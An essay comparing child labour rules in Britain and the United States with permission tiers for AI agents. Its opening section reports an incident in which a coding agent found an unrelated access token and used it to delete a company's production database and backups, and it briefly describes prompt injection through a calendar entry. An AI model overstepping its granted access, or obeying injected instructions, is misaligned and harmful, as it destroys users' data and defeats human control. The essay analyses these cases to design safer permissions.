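# Age-based work rules for minors as a model for AI agent permissions

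## How age limits on work and permissions for AI agents are built

Age-based work rules set what paid work minors may do at each age, and they usually allow some tasks and hours while forbidding others. In the United States, a 15-year-old may stock supermarket shelves until 7 p.m., or 9 p.m. in summer, but may not run the meat slicer. No one under 18 may run the slicer, according to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #43* (2016). Companies can write similar rules for the AI agents they use, such as letting an agent read the customer database but not delete anything from it.

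An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. A tool call is a single request to a tool, such as to run a command, look up a record or send a payment. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to outside software, a server publishes a list of tools with descriptions, and the model can choose among them on its own. A permission tier is a set of actions an agent may take and the conditions on them, such as a person's approval or a spending cap. Its counterpart in labour law is the age band, such as 14 to 15, which has its own set of work rules.

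The distinction between permission to read data and permission to delete it matters in practice. On April 24, 2026, PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, lost the live production database its customers depended on. According to Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything* (2026), the founder had given a coding agent a routine job in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing). The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. When its credentials failed to match, it searched unrelated files and found an access token meant only for managing web domains. The token also allowed storage to be deleted, and the agent used it to delete the production volume. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that the backups were also deleted and the outage lasted 30 hours.

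For nearly two centuries, labour law has let people do some tasks and not others. Which parts of that system can apply to AI agents? And where do thresholds based on a proxy, such as age, go wrong?

### The six parts of a graduated scheme

Any scheme that allows some tasks and forbids others has to specify six things. The table lists them for a young worker in the United States and for an AI agent with access to a company's systems.

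| Part | Young worker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Age, counted from the date of birth | The agent's identity and credentials |
| Which tasks | Lists of permitted and banned jobs | The tools within its reach, and what each can change |
| Under what limits | Hours per day and week, latest finishing time | Caps on the number of calls, on spending or on running time |
| With whose consent | Working papers, in many states | A person's approval of a single tool call |
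| Under whose supervision | A school, in work-study programs | A person who can stop the agent, or monitoring software |
| Who checks and punishes | Federal investigators, who can fine the employer | Whoever reads the logs and can withdraw access |

The Model Context Protocol touches on most of the right-hand column. It requires servers to control access and limit the rate of calls. It recommends that the programs connecting to them ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and keep a log for audit, and that a human always be able to refuse a call. As a technical standard, it cannot impose fines, so any punishment has to come from contracts or the law.

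Designers of agent systems easily mistake a check on who qualifies for a check on which tasks are allowed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that identity and access systems establish who is making a request, but not what the agent is about to do or why. The PocketOS deletion, for example, went through because the token was genuine. A labour inspector who checked only birth certificates would likewise miss a 15-year-old working at a slicer. After another deletion, in July 2025, the coding company Replit introduced limits on tasks that do not depend on how trustworthy the agent is. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases and a planning-only mode, as Fortune (2025) reported.

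A task list also needs a default for tasks its drafters overlooked. For 14- and 15-year-olds, the Department of Labor prohibits any job that the regulations do not expressly permit. The standard for labeling an AI agent's tools has a similarly cautious default, treating a tool with no labels as potentially destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes one label for read-only tools and another for destructive ones, so that a program can run the first kind without asking and require confirmation for the second. Yet it calls every label a hint. A dishonest server can mark a tool read-only and use it to delete files, so it tells developers to put real guarantees in network controls and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

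Whether a task is acceptable can depend on the circumstances. A 14-year-old may do office work but may not use a ladder, so stocking office shelves from a ladder appears to be unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) Child Labor Provisions* (2016). The problem is much larger with agents. The Model Context Protocol maintainers borrow the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker may hide an instruction in a calendar entry, and the agent, which cannot reliably tell it apart from what its user wants, may send the private data out. Whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent has in the same session, so banning tools one at a time will miss some of the danger.

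### Proxies and their two errors

Employers and legislatures use age mostly as a proxy for qualities that tend to come with it but are harder to observe, such as judgment, strength, attention and a sense of danger. In *Kimel v. Florida Bd. of Regents* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows states to use age "as a proxy for other qualities, abilities, or characteristics" and does not require age to match those qualities with "razorlike precision".

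Every threshold on a proxy, such as age, wrongly permits some people who are unfit for the task and wrongly refuses some who are fit. Legislators know this when they set an age limit. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the example of a driving age of 16, which keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some irresponsible older teenagers drive.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fifteen-year-olds, 700 can do a certain task safely, and in a group of 1,000 seventeen-year-olds, 900 can. An age limit of 16 wrongly refuses 700 of the younger group and wrongly permits 100 of the older group. Suppose everyone instead took a test that is wrong for 10% of the 1,600 people who can do the task safely and 10% of the 400 who cannot. It would wrongly refuse 160 people and wrongly permit 40. Testing would therefore make fewer errors of both kinds than the age limit, but it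 would require 2,000 tests and an honest examiner.

| Scheme (invented figures) | Wrongly refused | Wrongly permitted | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 15 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Age limit of 16 | 700 | 100 | 0 |
| Age limit of 18 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual test only | 160 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Age limit of 16, then the test | 790 | 10 | 1,000 |

Moving the age limit up or down only exchanges one error for the other. The best row depends on how much worse it is to admit an unfit person than to exclude a fit one. If a wrong permission does as much harm as ten wrong refusals, the age limit of 16 scores 700 plus 1,000, or 1,700. A ban up to 18 scores 1,600 and the test alone 560, so testing is the best choice unless 2,000 tests are a greater burden than 1,040 wrong refusals. If a wrong permission is a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal, because somebody might lose a hand or die,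 the test scores 4,160 and the age limit combined with the test 1,790. The flat ban still scores 1,600, so admitting nobody is then better than relying on a fairly accurate test.

This partly explains why a 15-year-old may be allowed to work in the stockroom but not to use the slicer. The same reasoning applies to database permissions. An agent that reads the wrong record has usually done less damage than one that deletes the only copy, so an agent can reasonably be allowed to read records but not delete them, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate in both tasks.

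These figures depend heavily on the examiner's honesty. If employers who need staff pressure the examiner into passing half of the unfit candidates, 200 of them get through, twice as many as under the age limit of 16. The test is safer than the age limit only if it passes fewer than a quarter of the unfit candidates.

### Why lawmakers keep the cruder rule

In theory, then, an honestly run individual test is often better, yet legislatures still choose age limits. Legal scholars describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule specifies what is allowed before anyone acts, as when the law bars anyone under 18 from operating a meat slicer. Under a standard, a judge or an official decides afterwards whether, for example, an employer gave a young worker a task beyond that worker's ability.

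Cost is the plainest reason to set a fixed age limit instead of a general standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) observes that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more each time somebody has to interpret or apply them. Lawmakers draft a law once, but employers apply it in every hiring decision, so the case for a rule grows with the number of decisions it governs. Rules are also more predictable, since a shop manager can work out from a date of birth, in seconds, whether a new employee may use the slicer. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily learn how it applies to them.

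Kaplow also distinguishes whether a law's content is set in advance from how detailed that content is, two questions that critics of age limits tend to confuse. A rule set in advance can still be detailed. Detailed rules are burdensome for people because every employer has to learn them. Software can check each tool call against a list of thousands of entries with very little computation, so designers of permission tiers have less justification than legislatures for crude categories, at least when a program can detect the relevant facts.

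The strongest defence of a fixed age cutoff comes from contract law, which lets people under 18 cancel most agreements. Preston and Crowther (2012), in *Minor Restrictions*, concede that the line at 18 is arbitrary and that some younger people are more mature than some adults will ever be. But they doubt that hearings on each minor's maturity would produce fewer mistakes, and they expect such hearings to be expensive and to leave both sides uncertain in the meantime. They rely partly on the Supreme Court's remark, in the 2005 death-penalty case *Roper v. Simmons*, that even expert psychologists struggle to tell a young offender's passing immaturity from lasting corruption. That remark is weaker support for age limits on work, because whether a teenager can handle a particular machine is a narrower question than character, and a supervisor can watch the teenager try.

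Preston and Crowther's point about pressure, that individual assessment favours repeat players, applies better here. A seller with thousands of contracts with minors can afford long lawsuits that set helpful precedents, while a minor who wants to escape one contract cannot. An employer who needs forty young workers is in much the same position with an examiner, and so might be a software company that wants its agent approved for a wider tier.

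Schauer thinks writers often overstate the virtues of predictability, and he gives more weight to the fallibility of decision-makers and the division of power. Someone who is allowed to set a rule aside whenever its result seems silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly. If following the rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases and free judgment leads to ten, the rule is better, even though each of the six looks indefensible on its own. He does not claim that rules always lead to fewer mistakes. In the invented figures above, an honest test leads to 200 mistakes and the age limit of 16 leads to 800.

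Schauer's argument about power holds whatever the result of that count. He imagines a police officer who concludes, perhaps correctly, that wiretapping a suspect without the required court order would be the best thing to do. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer make that exception, because applying a rule and revising it are separate jobs, and somebody has to decide who may revise it. He adds that whoever designs a decision system may sensibly allow for people who underestimate their own errors. The PocketOS agent was in a somewhat similar position when it met an obstacle in its assigned task and removed it in a way nobody had approved. An agent with better judgment might have stopped, but a token without permission to delete would have protected the database regardless of the agent's judgment.

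Lawmakers sometimes use individual assessment. Judges in custody disputes weigh a child's wishes according to that child's maturity. Preston and Crowther explain that this is workable because the dispute is already in court, the parents supply plenty of evidence, and no stranger had to guess at the child's maturity beforehand. Work rules sometimes require a test as well as a minimum age. According to the Department of Labor, a 15-year-old may be a lifeguard at an ordinary swimming pool after training and certification by the American Red Cross or a similar body, but a 14-year-old may not, even with a certificate. The age limit reduces the number of candidates to examine, and the examination catches some unfit candidates who are old enough.

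Using age as a proxy assumes that age is easy to verify. Preston and Crowther call the age line easy to apply "in a country where everyone has a birth certificate". Without a birth certificate, an inspector has to estimate a child's age from height, teeth or a parent's word, so the rule again requires an individual assessment. The employer wants the labour and the family often needs the wage, which gives both a reason to overstate the child's age.

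## Britain's Factory Act of 1833: age limits without proof of age

Britain's *Factories Act 1833* set age limits for textile mills, although working families had no reliable proof of a child's date of birth. It covered mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power to process cotton, wool, flax, silk and similar fibres. According to *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England*, a study of factory children's heights, about 56,000 children under 13 worked in textile factories in 1835, roughly one in six of the workforce.

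The Act created three age bands:

| Age | Longest day | Longest week | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | No work, except in silk mills | – | – |
| 9 to 12 | 9 hours (10 in silk mills) | 48 hours | No night work; two hours of school a day, six days a week |
| 13 to 17 | 12 hours | 69 hours | No work between 8:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. |

Parliament phased in the middle band over thirty months, which gave mill owners time to find other labour. The nine-hour limit applied to children under 11 from the end of February 1834, to those under 12 a year later, and to those under 13 a year after that.

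Parents and employers had reason to overstate a child's age at both limits. Children could work 48 hours a week for pay from age nine and 69 hours from age thirteen, when they also no longer had to attend school. The penalties were small by comparison, at £1 to £20 for an employer and 20 shillings for a parent, and four inspectors covered the whole United Kingdom. Magistrates could impose only one penalty per day for each kind of offence, so overworking fifty children cost an owner no more than overworking one.

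### Hours counted across mills

If the daily limit had applied to each mill separately, a child could have worked nine hours in one and then walked to another. Section 10 closed this gap by attaching the limit to the child. Someone who had done five hours in one mill could do only four more elsewhere that day, and no more than 48 hours a week in all mills together. (A company running several AI agents could likewise give them one spending cap to share.)

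A child's total hours across two mills were hard to check because Section 10 did not oblige the first mill to tell the second how long the child had already worked. Inspectors could order a mill to keep a register of children's attendance, but it covered only that mill, and the owner's own staff filled it in. Section 24 eased the problem. If a child stayed inside the factory walls for more than nine hours, the owner was liable as if the child had worked the whole time, so the inspector needed no evidence of actual work. Time spent in schoolrooms, open playgrounds and waiting rooms without machinery did not count.

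Even within a single mill, adding up hours proved unreliable. Martin's *Leonard Horner* (1969), a short biography of the best-known factory inspector, describes "false relays", a form of shift work that left inspectors unable to tell how long a group of children had been working. Parliament gradually moved from limiting total hours to restricting the times of day when people could work. Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act* explains that from 1844 a child could normally work in the morning or the afternoon but not both. From 1853, all the women and minors in a factory had to work within the same twelve hours. The *Factory Act 1874* still barred a child who had worked before noon from working after one o'clock. Under this rule, an inspector who found a child working at three in the afternoon had to show only that the child had also worked that morning.

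### A certificate of strength as proof of age

Section 11 required a surgeon's certificate for every child aged 9 to 12. The surgeon had to examine the child in person and confirm that he or she had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old. An inspector or magistrate then had to countersign the certificate within three months, after which it counted as sufficient evidence of the child's age. Anyone under 18 who worked more than nine hours a day needed a certificate showing that they were over 13. Parliament left the wording of any new form to the inspectors.

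The reasoning was circular. Parliament used age as a proxy for fitness, but nobody could establish a child's age, so surgeons judged the child's body, and their judgment legally counted as proof of age. A sturdy seven-year-old could therefore be certified as nine, while a small ten-year-old might get no certificate.

Other documents helped little. Parish registers recorded baptisms, which took place at widely varying ages. Kirby (2014) concludes in *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth* that the inspectors soon found the Act's age clauses largely unworkable.

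### False certificates

The Act sent children to a surgeon in their own neighbourhood, which was a poor choice. The London dentist Edwin Saunders recalls in *The Teeth a Test of Age* (1837) that a committee of inquiry had recommended specially appointed doctors from outside the immediate area, because a local doctor's income might depend on the parents. Employers could also put pressure on the surgeon. In June 1835 Charles Hindley told the House of Commons that, according to a Manchester manufacturer, a surgeon would certify a child under ten as twelve if the manufacturer said the child would be useful. This account, recorded in Hansard, the official report of debates, is second-hand, but the surgeon did have a reason to oblige because he earned sixpence for each certificate.

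Rickards, the Manchester inspector, had already tried to remedy this by accepting certificates only from 150 surgeons he had chosen and by demanding a new one whenever a child changed employer. Members of Parliament complained that sixpence, at least a sixth of a week's wages, was a heavy charge for people who earned three shillings a week or less. Hindley also doubted that the Act gave an inspector such powers.

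Families also deceived careful surgeons. According to Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*, another member, J. S. Poulter, told the Commons in 1836 that parents dressed children to look older and that he could name eleven-year-olds whose certificates said they were thirteen. Saunders describes a simpler trick, in which a thirteen-year-old applied in her ten-year-old sister's name and then gave her sister the certificate.

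Leonard Horner, the factory inspector for Lancashire, found one such case near Bury in November 1838. He reported to the Home Secretary in *Inspectors of Factories* (1839) that a girl was working twelve hours a day on a certificate, issued in August 1836, that gave her age as thirteen. Her father, who employed her as his assistant in the mill, admitted that she was still only eleven. She had been little more than nine when she began working those hours. The surgeon who had signed the certificate could not explain it. Horner believed that the mill's owner had known nothing, and an owner who held a certificate had little reason to check further.

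Horner blamed parents, and the adult spinners who hired child assistants, as much as he blamed the masters, and reported that forged baptism certificates were becoming more common. Families had a lot to lose, since children brought in about 28% of the income in households where the father worked in a factory, according to *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England*. Forging a certificate could bring two months in prison, but Martin finds that Horner usually dealt with certificate offences by persuasion because they were trivial or difficult to prove.

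### Height, and Horner's rule

Some surgeons judged age by height. James Harrison, a doctor in Preston, told Horner that employers and parents rarely told him the truth, so he had set minimum heights of 4 feet 1 inch for an eleven-year-old, 4 feet 2 for a twelve-year-old and 4 feet 3 for a thirteen-year-old. Saunders relays a report that parents stuffed cotton into their children's stockings to gain an inch or slightly more, enough on Harrison's scale for a twelve-year-old to pass as thirteen.

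Horner issued his own minimum heights: 3 feet 10 inches for age nine and a little over 4 feet 3 inches for age thirteen, with exceptions for unusually muscular children. Saunders thought these cruelly low, since two other observers put the average nine-year-old at 4 feet or 4 feet 1 inch. His comparison is unfair to Horner because a minimum set at the average height would have turned away about half of all genuine nine-year-olds. A lower minimum admits more of them, but also more tall eight-year-olds.

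Horner then told surgeons to rely on strength and appearance even when they knew the child's age. A surgeon who was certain that a child was no more than twelve could still write "thirteen" on the certificate if the child had the strength and appearance of a thirteen-year-old. In effect, Horner had gone back to judging children by fitness instead of age, though the certificate still stated an age.

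If the law's purpose was to spare children work beyond their strength, judging their strength directly fit that purpose better than guessing their age. It also made lies about age pointless. Saunders objected on medical grounds. He argued that a child who had grown early needed more rest, because growth used up the body's resources, and that a large, robust child might suffer more from long hours than a small one. On that view, Horner's surgeons were selecting some of the children most at risk for long hours. Saunders cites the opinion of leading physiologists but gives no measurements of harm.

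The government's lawyers rejected the rule. On 20 March 1837 the Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, told the Commons that he had referred a complaint received in January to the law officers. In their opinion, judging age by strength and appearance, without regard to other evidence of actual age, did not conform with the spirit of the Act. Russell had ordered Horner to comply with that opinion. He added that the rule had probably come from a wish to prevent fraud. According to Hansard, the Attorney-General declined to give the grounds for the opinion on the spot when Hindley asked for them.

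The text of the Act supports the lawyers more clearly on the age limit of thirteen than on the limit of nine. The form for younger children covered only strength and appearance. At thirteen, the certificate had to prove age, and under section 15 an employer without a certificate could avoid the penalty by showing that the worker was old enough. Parliament evidently meant true age to decide the matter whenever someone could prove it.

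Horner seems not to have been persuaded. According to his report for 1852, which Martin cites, he was still telling surgeons to judge children by strength and appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases, even though many children had birth certificates by then. Martin calls this instruction probably quite illegitimate.

### Saunders's study of teeth

Saunders wanted a bodily sign that followed age closely and parents could not fake. He chose the permanent teeth, which come through in a fairly regular order between about seven and fourteen. Under his scheme, a child should have four new central incisors, four lateral incisors and four first molars by age nine. The second molars, at the back, were the most important sign that a child had reached thirteen.

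Saunders was 22 when he began, according to Richards's *Dentistry in England in the 1840s*. He examined 1,046 children, mostly in London charity schools and church-run National schools, and compared their teeth with their recorded ages. Of 708 nine-year-olds, 389 (55%) had the full set for their age. When he counted the fourth tooth of a group as present if the other three had come through, the figure rose to 530 (75%). He would have put another 126 at eight and a half and the remaining 52 at eight. Of 338 thirteen-year-olds, he judged that 294 (87%) could confidently have been passed as thirteen.

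These figures show that a dental test would have wrongly refused a quarter of the nine-year-olds and an eighth of the thirteen-year-olds. The more important error for the Factory Act was passing eight-year-olds as nine and twelve-year-olds as thirteen, and Saunders published no results for those ages. He also had no independent check on the ages he used. When one girl listed as nine had the teeth of a thirteen-year-old, he supposed that her recorded age was wrong, but found no register that could settle it. He may well have been right, but recorded ages can't prove the test accurate if they are rejected whenever the test disagrees with them.

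Saunders showed how badly height could mislead. At the Foundling Hospital he measured two boys, one aged eight years and four months and the other three months older. The younger was five and a half inches taller, but Saunders found the older boy much stronger, with more advanced teeth. The example also slightly supports Horner, since a surgeon who felt both boys' pulses and judged their strength would have preferred the older boy too. Saunders conceded that teeth, like a perfect birth register, indicate age and not strength.

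The profession received Saunders's work well. An anonymous reviewer, in an 1838 notice also titled *The Teeth a Test of Age*, thought the evidence strong enough to rank teeth above every other test yet proposed, but repeated that teeth did not indicate strength. *The Teeth from a Medico-Legal Aspect*, published in a dental journal in 1883, reported that a much larger series of examinations by the dentist S. Cartwright had generally confirmed Saunders's data.

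Modern results are less favourable to using teeth as proof of age. Wilmott, Hector and Liversidge, in *Accuracy of estimating age from eruption levels of mandibular teeth*, used X-rays of 946 children whose ages they knew. Estimates were fairly good for teeth that come through early. For a partly erupted second molar, two published standards were right on average, but the errors for individual children had a standard deviation of almost 1.4 years. If those errors follow a bell curve, nearly half the estimates are more than a year out, which is too inaccurate for a law that distinguishes twelve from thirteen.

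### Appointed surgeons and birth certificates

Parliament next regulated the examiners. The *Factories Act 1844* let inspectors appoint certifying surgeons for each district, issue regulations for them and dismiss them, subject to an appeal to the Home Secretary. No surgeon who occupied a factory or had a financial interest in one could be appointed. Families could still use another qualified doctor, but a magistrate then had to countersign the certificate in the child's presence, with proof that the doctor had examined that same child. The magistrate could not be a factory occupier, or an occupier's father, son or brother. The proof of identity was meant to stop older sisters from being examined in place of younger children, and the restriction on magistrates was aimed at mill owners who held that office.

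Rickards's list of 150 surgeons now had a proper legal basis. A surgeon with no stake in a mill might resist pressure from an employer, but he still had to judge a child's age from the child's body alone. The same Act lowered the starting age to eight, though it also cut the younger children's day to six and a half hours.

Civil registration of births slowly made it possible to prove a child's age. It began in England and Wales in the late 1830s, and Kirby estimates that nine-year-olds could first show reliable proof of age in 1846. Thirteen-year-olds could not have done so until about 1850. Scotland legislated for registration only in 1854, so inspectors there could not properly enforce the age limits until the mid-1860s. In the early registers, clerks often left the child's name blank, and some registrars invented entries because the state paid them for each one. The sixpenny fee had given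 surgeons a similar incentive.

Accurate records also did not protect children whom inspectors never saw. In 1850 a constable searched the privies of a mill at Earby and found thirteen illegally employed children, whom the owner had reportedly hidden there.

By 1878 the surgeons' task had changed, and the headings of that year's Factory and Workshop Act refer to "certificates of fitness". Since birth records now established age, a surgeon could judge whether a child was fit for the work and say so openly, roughly as Horner had wanted.

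### Errors along a chain of proxies

Using one proxy to estimate another usually adds together the errors of both. Suppose that 600 thirteen-year-olds and 400 twelve-year-olds apply for the longer working day, and that 480 of the older children and 200 of the younger can work those hours without harm. A dental examiner, estimating age from teeth, passes 90% of the thirteen-year-olds and 30% of the twelve-year-olds, whether or not they are fit. In the same example, a surgeon who ignores age and judges strength is wrong about one child in five.

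| Test (invented figures) | Unfit children admitted | Fit children refused |
|---|---|---|
| True age, from a perfect register | 120 | 200 |
| Age estimated from teeth | 168 | 188 |
| Strength, judged honestly | 64 | 136 |
| Strength, with half of the unfit passed under pressure | 160 | 136 |

Estimating children's ages from their teeth admits 48 more unfit children than knowing their real ages would. Judging strength does better than even a perfect register, because it does not rely on age. This is the strongest argument for Horner's rule, but it assumes that the surgeon is honest and that strength is the right thing to judge. If Saunders was right that fast-growing children were the most easily harmed, the surgeon would be wrong far more often than one time in five.

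The incentive to cheat damages a height test more than the test's ordinary inaccuracy does. Height is a rough guide to age when children are measured honestly, and a much worse one once parents know that an extra inch can make a child pass for a year older. False ages can also distort the minimum height itself. *The Physical Stature of Children in Northern English Factory Districts, 1837* describes a survey in which certifying surgeons recorded the heights of 16,402 factory children aged eight to fourteen. If some of the children recorded as thirteen in such a survey are really twelve, the average height for thirteen comes out too low, and a minimum based on it will let in more twelve-year-olds.

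A birth record avoids most of this because a registrar normally makes it years before anyone wants the child to earn a wage. But a child can present someone else's record, so people still get around age limits with borrowed or false identity papers.

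## United States federal law: restricted hours and lists of banned tasks

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 governs most paid work by American minors outside farming. Britain's 1833 Act mainly limited children's hours in mills, whereas the American law also restricts which tasks minors may do. It defines "oppressive child labor" as employing anyone under 16, or employing a 16- or 17-year-old in an occupation that the Secretary of Labor has declared particularly hazardous or detrimental to health or well-being. The Secretary may allow 14- and 15-year-olds to work in jobs outside mining and manufacturing if the work does not interfere with their schooling or health. Farm work and a few jobs such as newspaper delivery have looser rules.

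The Act covers any business that has at least two employees in interstate commerce and at least $500,000 in annual sales, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It also covers minors in smaller businesses if they, for example, complete credit card transactions. Where state law is stricter, the employer must follow it.

### Opposite defaults at 15 and 16

| Age | Federal limits on hours | Tasks | A job on no list |
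|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 | Outside school hours; 3 hours on a school day, 8 on other days; 18 hours in a school week, 40 in other weeks; 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. (9 p.m. from June 1 to Labor Day) | Only those the Department of Labor lists as permitted | Forbidden |
| 16–17 | None | All except those in 17 hazardous occupations orders | Allowed |
| 18 and over | None | All | Allowed |

For the younger band, the weekly limits restrict work more than the daily ones. The daily limits alone would allow 31 hours in a school week, with three on each of five school days and eight on each weekend day, but the weekly limit is 18. "School hours" means the hours of the local public school district, even for a teenager who attends a private school or is homeschooled, so the district's timetable is a proxy too.

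Two school-run programs relax the hours. One lets 14- and 15-year-olds who need help to stay motivated at school work during school hours and for up to 23 hours in a school week. The state education department needs federal approval for this program, and the approval lasts two years. The other program is for pupils preparing for college. It keeps the 18-hour limit but lets them work a full eight-hour day during school time once a week, and twice in every fourth week. Participants in both programs are still barred from all the hazardous occupations.

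All federal limits on working hours end at age 16. Under federal law, a 16-year-old could work through the night and go to school in the morning, though many states would not allow it.

Workers aged 14 and 15 may do only the jobs that the Department of Labor lists as permitted, but the default reverses at 16. According to the Department's handbook for federal investigators, *Child Labor* (2016), 16- and 17-year-olds may do any job the Secretary of Labor has not declared hazardous. If a warehouse firm invents a new kind of job, a 15-year-old cannot take it until the Department adds it to the permitted list, while a 17-year-old can start immediately, unless an existing order already prohibits it, and continue until the Department issues one.

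A list of permitted tasks therefore tends to exclude harmless work, while a list of banned tasks tends to allow dangerous work that nobody has yet listed. An employer who wants a 15-year-old for a harmless unlisted job has a reason to ask for a change, but the first sign of a gap in the banned list may be an injury. Similarly, staff at companies that run AI agents soon complain when an agent lacks a permission they need, but nobody may notice a permission it should never have had until the agent uses it.

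The permitted list is very detailed. The Maine Department of Labor's *Report on Child Labor in Maine* (2025) reprints the federal text, under which a 15-year-old may:

- use a deep fryer only if a device lowers and raises the baskets automatically;
- move a container of grease only if it is no hotter than 100 °F;
- enter a freezer for a moment to fetch something, but not work in one;
- load a rake onto a truck for use on the job, but not a lawn mower or goods for sale;
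- work as a certified lifeguard at the bottom of a water slide, but not at the top.

A 15-year-old lifeguard may climb a ladder to reach the lifeguard chair, an exception to the general ban on ladders at that age. The list of permitted work also includes computer programming, as an example of intellectual work.

Employers have to learn these rules, and many phone to ask about them. Inspectors in Maine logged 1,973 inquiries about child labour in 2023 and 2024, including 442 about hazardous occupations and 341 about hours.

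### The seventeen hazardous occupations orders

The Department of Labor issued the orders one at a time between 1939 and 1963. Some cover a whole industry, others a material or a type of machine. The table draws on information from the Congressional Research Service and the Department. Its third column shows whether apprentices and student-learners aged 16 or over may do some of the banned work.

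| Order | Subject | Trainees exempt? | Example of work still allowed at 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making or storing explosives | No | Shops that sell ammunition |
| 2 | Driving, and riding outside a vehicle as a helper | No | Limited driving at 17 |
| 3 | Coal mining | No | Office and repair-shop jobs |
| 4 | Forestry, forest fires, logging, sawmills | No | Office jobs |
| 5 | Powered woodworking machines | Yes | Some support tasks in planing mills |
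| 6 | Radioactive substances and radiation | No | Medical sites with exposure under 0.5 rem a year |
| 7 | Forklifts, cranes and other hoists | No | Garage lifts for cars |
| 8 | Machines that form, punch or shear metal | Yes | Milling and boring machines |
| 9 | Other mining | No | Warehouses and offices above ground |
| 10 | Meat-processing machines and slaughterhouses | Yes | Fish and seafood plants |
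| 11 | Bakery machines | No | Small countertop mixers |
| 12 | Balers, compactors, paper machines | Yes | Loading certain balers |
| 13 | Brick and tile making | No | Storage and shipping rooms |
| 14 | Power saws, shears, wood chippers | Yes | Some machines with fully automatic feed and ejection |
| 15 | Demolition and shipbreaking | No | Minor remodelling |
| 16 | Roofing and other work on a roof | Yes | None |
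| 17 | Trenching and excavation | Yes | Digging by hand to a depth of four feet |

For most of the machines, "operating" includes setting up, adjusting, repairing, oiling and cleaning. A 17-year-old in a delicatessen may not wash a slicer's parts by hand, even if someone else took it apart. The ban applies even if the shop uses the slicer only for cheese. People who write agent permissions must similarly decide whether a ban on running a program should also cover editing its settings.

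### Driving at 17

A 16-year-old may not drive on public roads for an employer, even with a full licence. In 1998 Congress allowed 17-year-olds to do so under a long list of conditions, which the regulation on Order 2 repeats:

- The vehicle weighs no more than 6,000 pounds fully loaded and has seat belts.
- The driver has a valid licence, has passed a state-approved course and had no moving violations when hired.
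- All driving is in daylight and within 30 miles of the workplace.
- The driver makes no more than two trips a day to deliver goods to customers, and no more than two to carry passengers other than fellow employees.
- There are never more than three passengers, and the driver does no towing, no route deliveries and no urgent deliveries.
- Driving takes up no more than a third of any working day and a fifth of the working week.

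Urgent deliveries include pizzas, bank deposits just before closing and passengers with a train to catch. Congress wanted to exclude jobs that tempt a driver to hurry. Haste is hard to measure, so the regulation uses the type of errand as a proxy. A florist's 17-year-old assistant may deliver a bouquet at noon, but probably not if the shop has promised it within half an hour.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. An employer can check the licence and the van's weight once, but needs a log of trips and times to show that driving took up less than a fifth of the working week.

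### Balers and compactors

Supermarkets crush cardboard boxes in balers and compactors, which can seriously injure or kill workers. Since 1996 federal law has let 16- and 17-year-olds load certain scrap paper balers and paper box compactors, but not operate or unload them. The machine must meet a national safety standard and be unable to run during loading. Its switch must have a key lock or similar control, and an employee aged 18 or over must keep the key. The switch must stay off when the machine is not in use, and a notice on the machine must explain what minors may and may not do.

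This rule relies very little on the teenager's judgment, because even a careless 16-year-old who leans into the machine is fairly safe as long as an adult has the key.

Even loading is illegal outside those conditions. *Child Labor Violations Are on the Rise* (Goodman, 2026) describes a sushi restaurant in Aurora, Colorado, that faced fines partly because a 17-year-old had loaded a trash compactor. The job looks the same to an employee whether or not the machine qualifies.

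### Patient lifts

Nursing homes and hospitals use powered lifts to move patients who cannot move themselves. The order on hoists exempted those with a capacity of up to one ton until 2010, when the Department removed the exemption and extended the ban to patient lifts as well as workshop hoists.

The Department then consulted the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute for workplace safety. NIOSH concluded in 2011 that many 16- and 17-year-olds could not safely operate the lifts alone, but might safely help as part of a team. In response, the Department kept the text of the order but adopted a policy of not citing employers when a trained minor assisted a trained adult.

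In September 2018 the Department proposed to let minors operate the lifts without that adult. It argued that using a lift is "safer for workers than the alternative method of manually lifting patients", according to Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine. Trainees would still have needed at least 75 hours of training, 16 of them supervised.

The Department was right that a ban on one task must be judged partly by what people do instead. No order forbids a 17-year-old to lift a patient by hand, which can badly injure the back. But the 2011 policy already offered a safer alternative, using the lift with an adult. The proposal would have made young workers safer only in homes too short of staff to provide an adult helper.

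Critics also disputed the evidence for the change. Khimm (2018) reports in *The Trump Administration is Scrapping a Child Labor Rule* that a group representing occupational safety workers found "no scientific evidence" for it. Shierholz, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, argued in a formal comment that the promised increase in young people's health care jobs did not stand up to scrutiny. The Department never finalized the proposal.

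### Apprentices and student-learners

Seven of the orders let apprentices and student-learners aged 16 or over do some of the banned work. An apprentice must work in a recognised trade and normally be registered with the government. A student-learner must be on a vocational course and have a written agreement, signed by the employer and the school, that includes safety instruction and a schedule of progressively harder work. For both, the hazardous work must be incidental to the training, intermittent and brief, and done under the "direct and close supervision" of an experienced worker.

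The Department interprets "brief" strictly, objecting to more than an hour of continuous hazardous work in a day or to such work taking up more than a fifth of the shift. A 2018 plan would have relaxed these limits. The Week's *The Trump administration could walk back laws designed to protect teenage workers* reported that trainees might have been able to do such work for full days under supervision.

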